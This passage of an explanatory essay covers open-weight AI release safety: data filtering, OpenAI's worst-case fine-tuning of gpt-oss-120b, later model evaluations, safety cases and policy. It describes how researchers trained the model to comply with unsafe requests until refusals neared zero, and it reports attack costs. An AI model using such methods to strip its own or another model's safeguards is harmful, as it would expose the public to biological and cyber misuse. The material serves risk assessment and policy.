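Current AI systems probably make such text cheaper to assemble, though how much cheaper is unclear. O'Brien and colleagues' filter processed their whole training collection in about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors, which would cost roughly $11,500 at $4 an hour per processor. Someone could use the same kind of software to find relevant documents and keep them instead of discarding them. However, the team trained its classifier partly on documents that experts had labelled, so the filter still depended on expert work.

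Language models can also write training material, but the results can be unpredictable, as O'Brien's team found with their false biology papers. Anthropic also screens requests to its closed models for signs of biological weapons work and can shut down accounts, according to a summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s reporting in *Media Monitor* (2026). An attacker could use an unfiltered open-weight model instead, but if that model knew enough to write the missing text, the attacker would have less reason to use the filtered one.

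For text models, data is probably a real obstacle today, especially for individuals. A developer can't count on this lasting and has little control over it after release.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, relevant data and at least $1 million for computing, but unable to train a comparable model from scratch. That budget is at least 20,000 times the price of O'Brien's attack.

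They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusals close to zero without harming its other abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from public and internal collections. They also had o3, a closed OpenAI model, insert errors into laboratory protocols from the internet, then trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles.

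They compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The table shows how the fine-tuned model did on OpenAI's four biology tests.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
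|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 1 point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Worse | Clearly better |

On four further tests by the non-profit SecureBio, gpt-oss with extra training did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. The extra training barely helped in cybersecurity, and the model failed in all five simulated networks when it was given no hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology with open-weight models. This contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

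The comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead, because the team did not fine-tune the other open-weight models or give them the same tools. But on the troubleshooting test, whose protocols came from experts' own laboratory work, gpt-oss clearly beat those models even before the attack. Its release therefore added to what open-weight models could do, at least on that test.

The study is only weak evidence about filtered data. OpenAI had removed harmful material, especially on biosecurity, from gpt-oss's pretraining data, and had separately cut several biology datasets by about half. To test the effect of the cut, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. After they removed the refusals from both models, the two did about equally well on biology. The team took this as a sign that the cut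 had no substantial effect, and that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

But halving the text on a subject might set a model back by a factor of only about two, whereas document filtering had an effect equivalent to cutting the training compute about 30-fold in Rathi and Radford's largest models. The two OpenAI models may also differ in other ways that hid a small effect. And the team did not train gpt-oss on the documents that the harmful-content filter had removed, though they acknowledge that doing so might have made it more capable.

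Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using the browser, and filtering doesn't prevent either. Someone with a filtered model that is good at searching might therefore get much of what they want without restoring the missing knowledge.

### Tests of open-weight models in 2026

Several developers have since published risk assessments of this general kind:

- The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which applies Meta's risk framework, tested the model's scientific knowledge, its help with laboratory protocols and its performance on private tasks closely related to harmful biological agents. It concluded that open release was unlikely to add to the risk of a chemical or biological catastrophe.
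- The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam's effect as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and says that outside evaluations supported this. In the biology tests, the model answered each knowledge question in a single turn without tools.
- The model card for Meta's open-weight *Muse Glimmer 30B* also covers chemical, biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks.

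Questioning the released version of a model doesn't show what it could do after an attack like OpenAI's. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should have to test a model under adversarial fine-tuning before publishing its weights. They also want developers to consider other changes users could make, such as merging the model with another or training a new model on its answers.

Even a demanding test can go out of date quickly. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers found that fine-tuning gpt-oss for cybersecurity barely improved it. A year later, in August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety testing because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had improved the model's coding and agentic work solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public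 since June. Z.ai has more expertise than most attackers, but its result shows that fine-tuning can add a lot to a model that anyone can download.

Government tests may also come too late to affect a release. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July, three weeks after Z.ai published the weights.

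### What can a developer properly claim?

Developers increasingly justify a release with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering could support an inability argument, that the model can't do the dangerous thing even when someone tampers with it.

The claim has to be narrower for an open-weight model. A developer could state what text the testers used for fine-tuning, how much they spent, how many settings they tried and what score the best attack reached. The developer would then have to explain why a model with that score isn't dangerous. A score below the unfiltered baseline wouldn't be enough, because the baseline is a poor measure of danger.

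A developer isn't justified in claiming that a real attack would take at least as much effort as the failed one, or in making a claim as strong as Casper's in the University of Oxford's announcement.

The argument also has to hold for years after release, because the published weights stay the same while attackers gain better methods, cheaper computing and perhaps someone else's collection of text. If an attack costs $10,000 today and the cost halves every year, it will cost $1,250 after three years.

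Filtering a new model's training data does little to limit attackers if they can already download an equally capable model trained on unfiltered data. Filtering therefore matters most for a model that is well ahead of other open-weight models, and its benefit may last only until an unfiltered model catches up, which could happen quickly. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

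However, if developers judge each release only against existing models, risk can build up gradually, because ten releases that each add a little could together add a great deal. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers also consider a model's absolute level of danger.

### Should filtering be a condition of release?

The best argument for requiring filtering is that nobody can add it after the weights are public. In tests, it has also survived fine-tuning better than other safeguards, and it can require little computation. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that running their classifier took 0.83% as much as training the model. If every leading developer had to filter, attackers would also have fewer unfiltered models to use.

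A rule that only required filtering would be easy to satisfy without achieving much. OpenAI reduced the biology data for gpt-oss and detected no effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that removed harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This lowered accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to random guessing, so much of the capability remained. O'Brien and colleagues found that leading developers who mention filtering don't say precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. It would make more sense to require a certain level of resistance to attack and let developers choose how to achieve it.

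Such a rule would work better for some dangers than others. The main evidence that filtering resists fine-tuning comes from biology and medicine. Much of the recent concern about open-weight models involves hacking, which depends heavily on general programming skill. A developer who removed enough text to prevent hacking might also ruin the model as a programming tool.

### Filtering as one layer of protection

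The case for treating filtering as one layer of defence is that a biological attack takes much more than a model with dangerous knowledge. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports on a study by the research organisation RAND that proposes nine measures, including restricting sensitive information, making weapon materials harder to get, detecting signs of misuse, and preparing the health system, partly to deter attackers.

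A single fine-tuning run may defeat several safeguards combined inside one model, but it can't defeat measures like these, such as a laboratory supplier's checks on its customers. Filtering could then be useful even if it only delays an attacker, because others would have more time to notice. This position fits the evidence best, but it can become an excuse for weak safeguards if each organisation assumes another will stop the attack.

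### Controlling access to weights or data

The case for withholding weights is that screening, monitoring and closing accounts work only while the developer controls the model. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* compares the expected harm from pandemics with the economic benefits of publishing a sufficiently capable model's weights. It argues that the benefits probably wouldn't outweigh the harm, because people could still use the model through the company's servers if the weights were withheld.

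Withholding weights has drawbacks. Outside researchers need them to study how models work and to test safeguards. The same essay lists this research as a benefit of open release because it could reduce the risk of humans losing control of AI. In *MIT Technology Review*'s article, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute said the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power.

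Staged release is a compromise that Z.ai used for GLM-5.3, first giving selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Thinking Machines Lab, which develops the open-weight Inkling models, proposes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) asking whether the model is safe and whether the outside world is ready for it, then choosing the most open option the evidence supports. Staging gives defenders time to prepare, but its protection ends once the weights are public. By late September, anyone could download GLM-5.3, and Anthropic was arguing that this created a major risk of cyberattacks.

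Controlling access to data would instead keep it scarce, which filtering depends on. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that protein models may need controls on access to the models or to the data. Restricting the sequences of a single viral family might be enough to prevent a specific capability. RAND's lead author, Steph Guerra, proposes tiers of access that would let legitimate scientists use the most sensitive datasets. Restricting data would work better for new data than for sequences that people have already copied, and it could slow research on vaccines and drugs.

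### Where governments stand

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) compared the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. It proposes tiers of openness based on a rigorous risk assessment.

The Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that it should include them. One objection is that users can remove the safeguards, so a review would test a different model from the one that criminals use. MacCarthy replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, and that a government could order hosting sites and cloud companies not to offer a model that failed its review. That would make the model harder to find and run, but it wouldn't affect copies already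 downloaded or services outside US jurisdiction. MacCarthy therefore also calls for cooperation with China.

China's president, Xi Jinping, has backed open weights while stressing human control over AI. Stanford researcher Graham Webster, cited in TNW's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, notes that China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. TNW also reported in August that Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. In November, Z.ai and Concordia AI published the framework by Tse and colleagues, which calls for adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.
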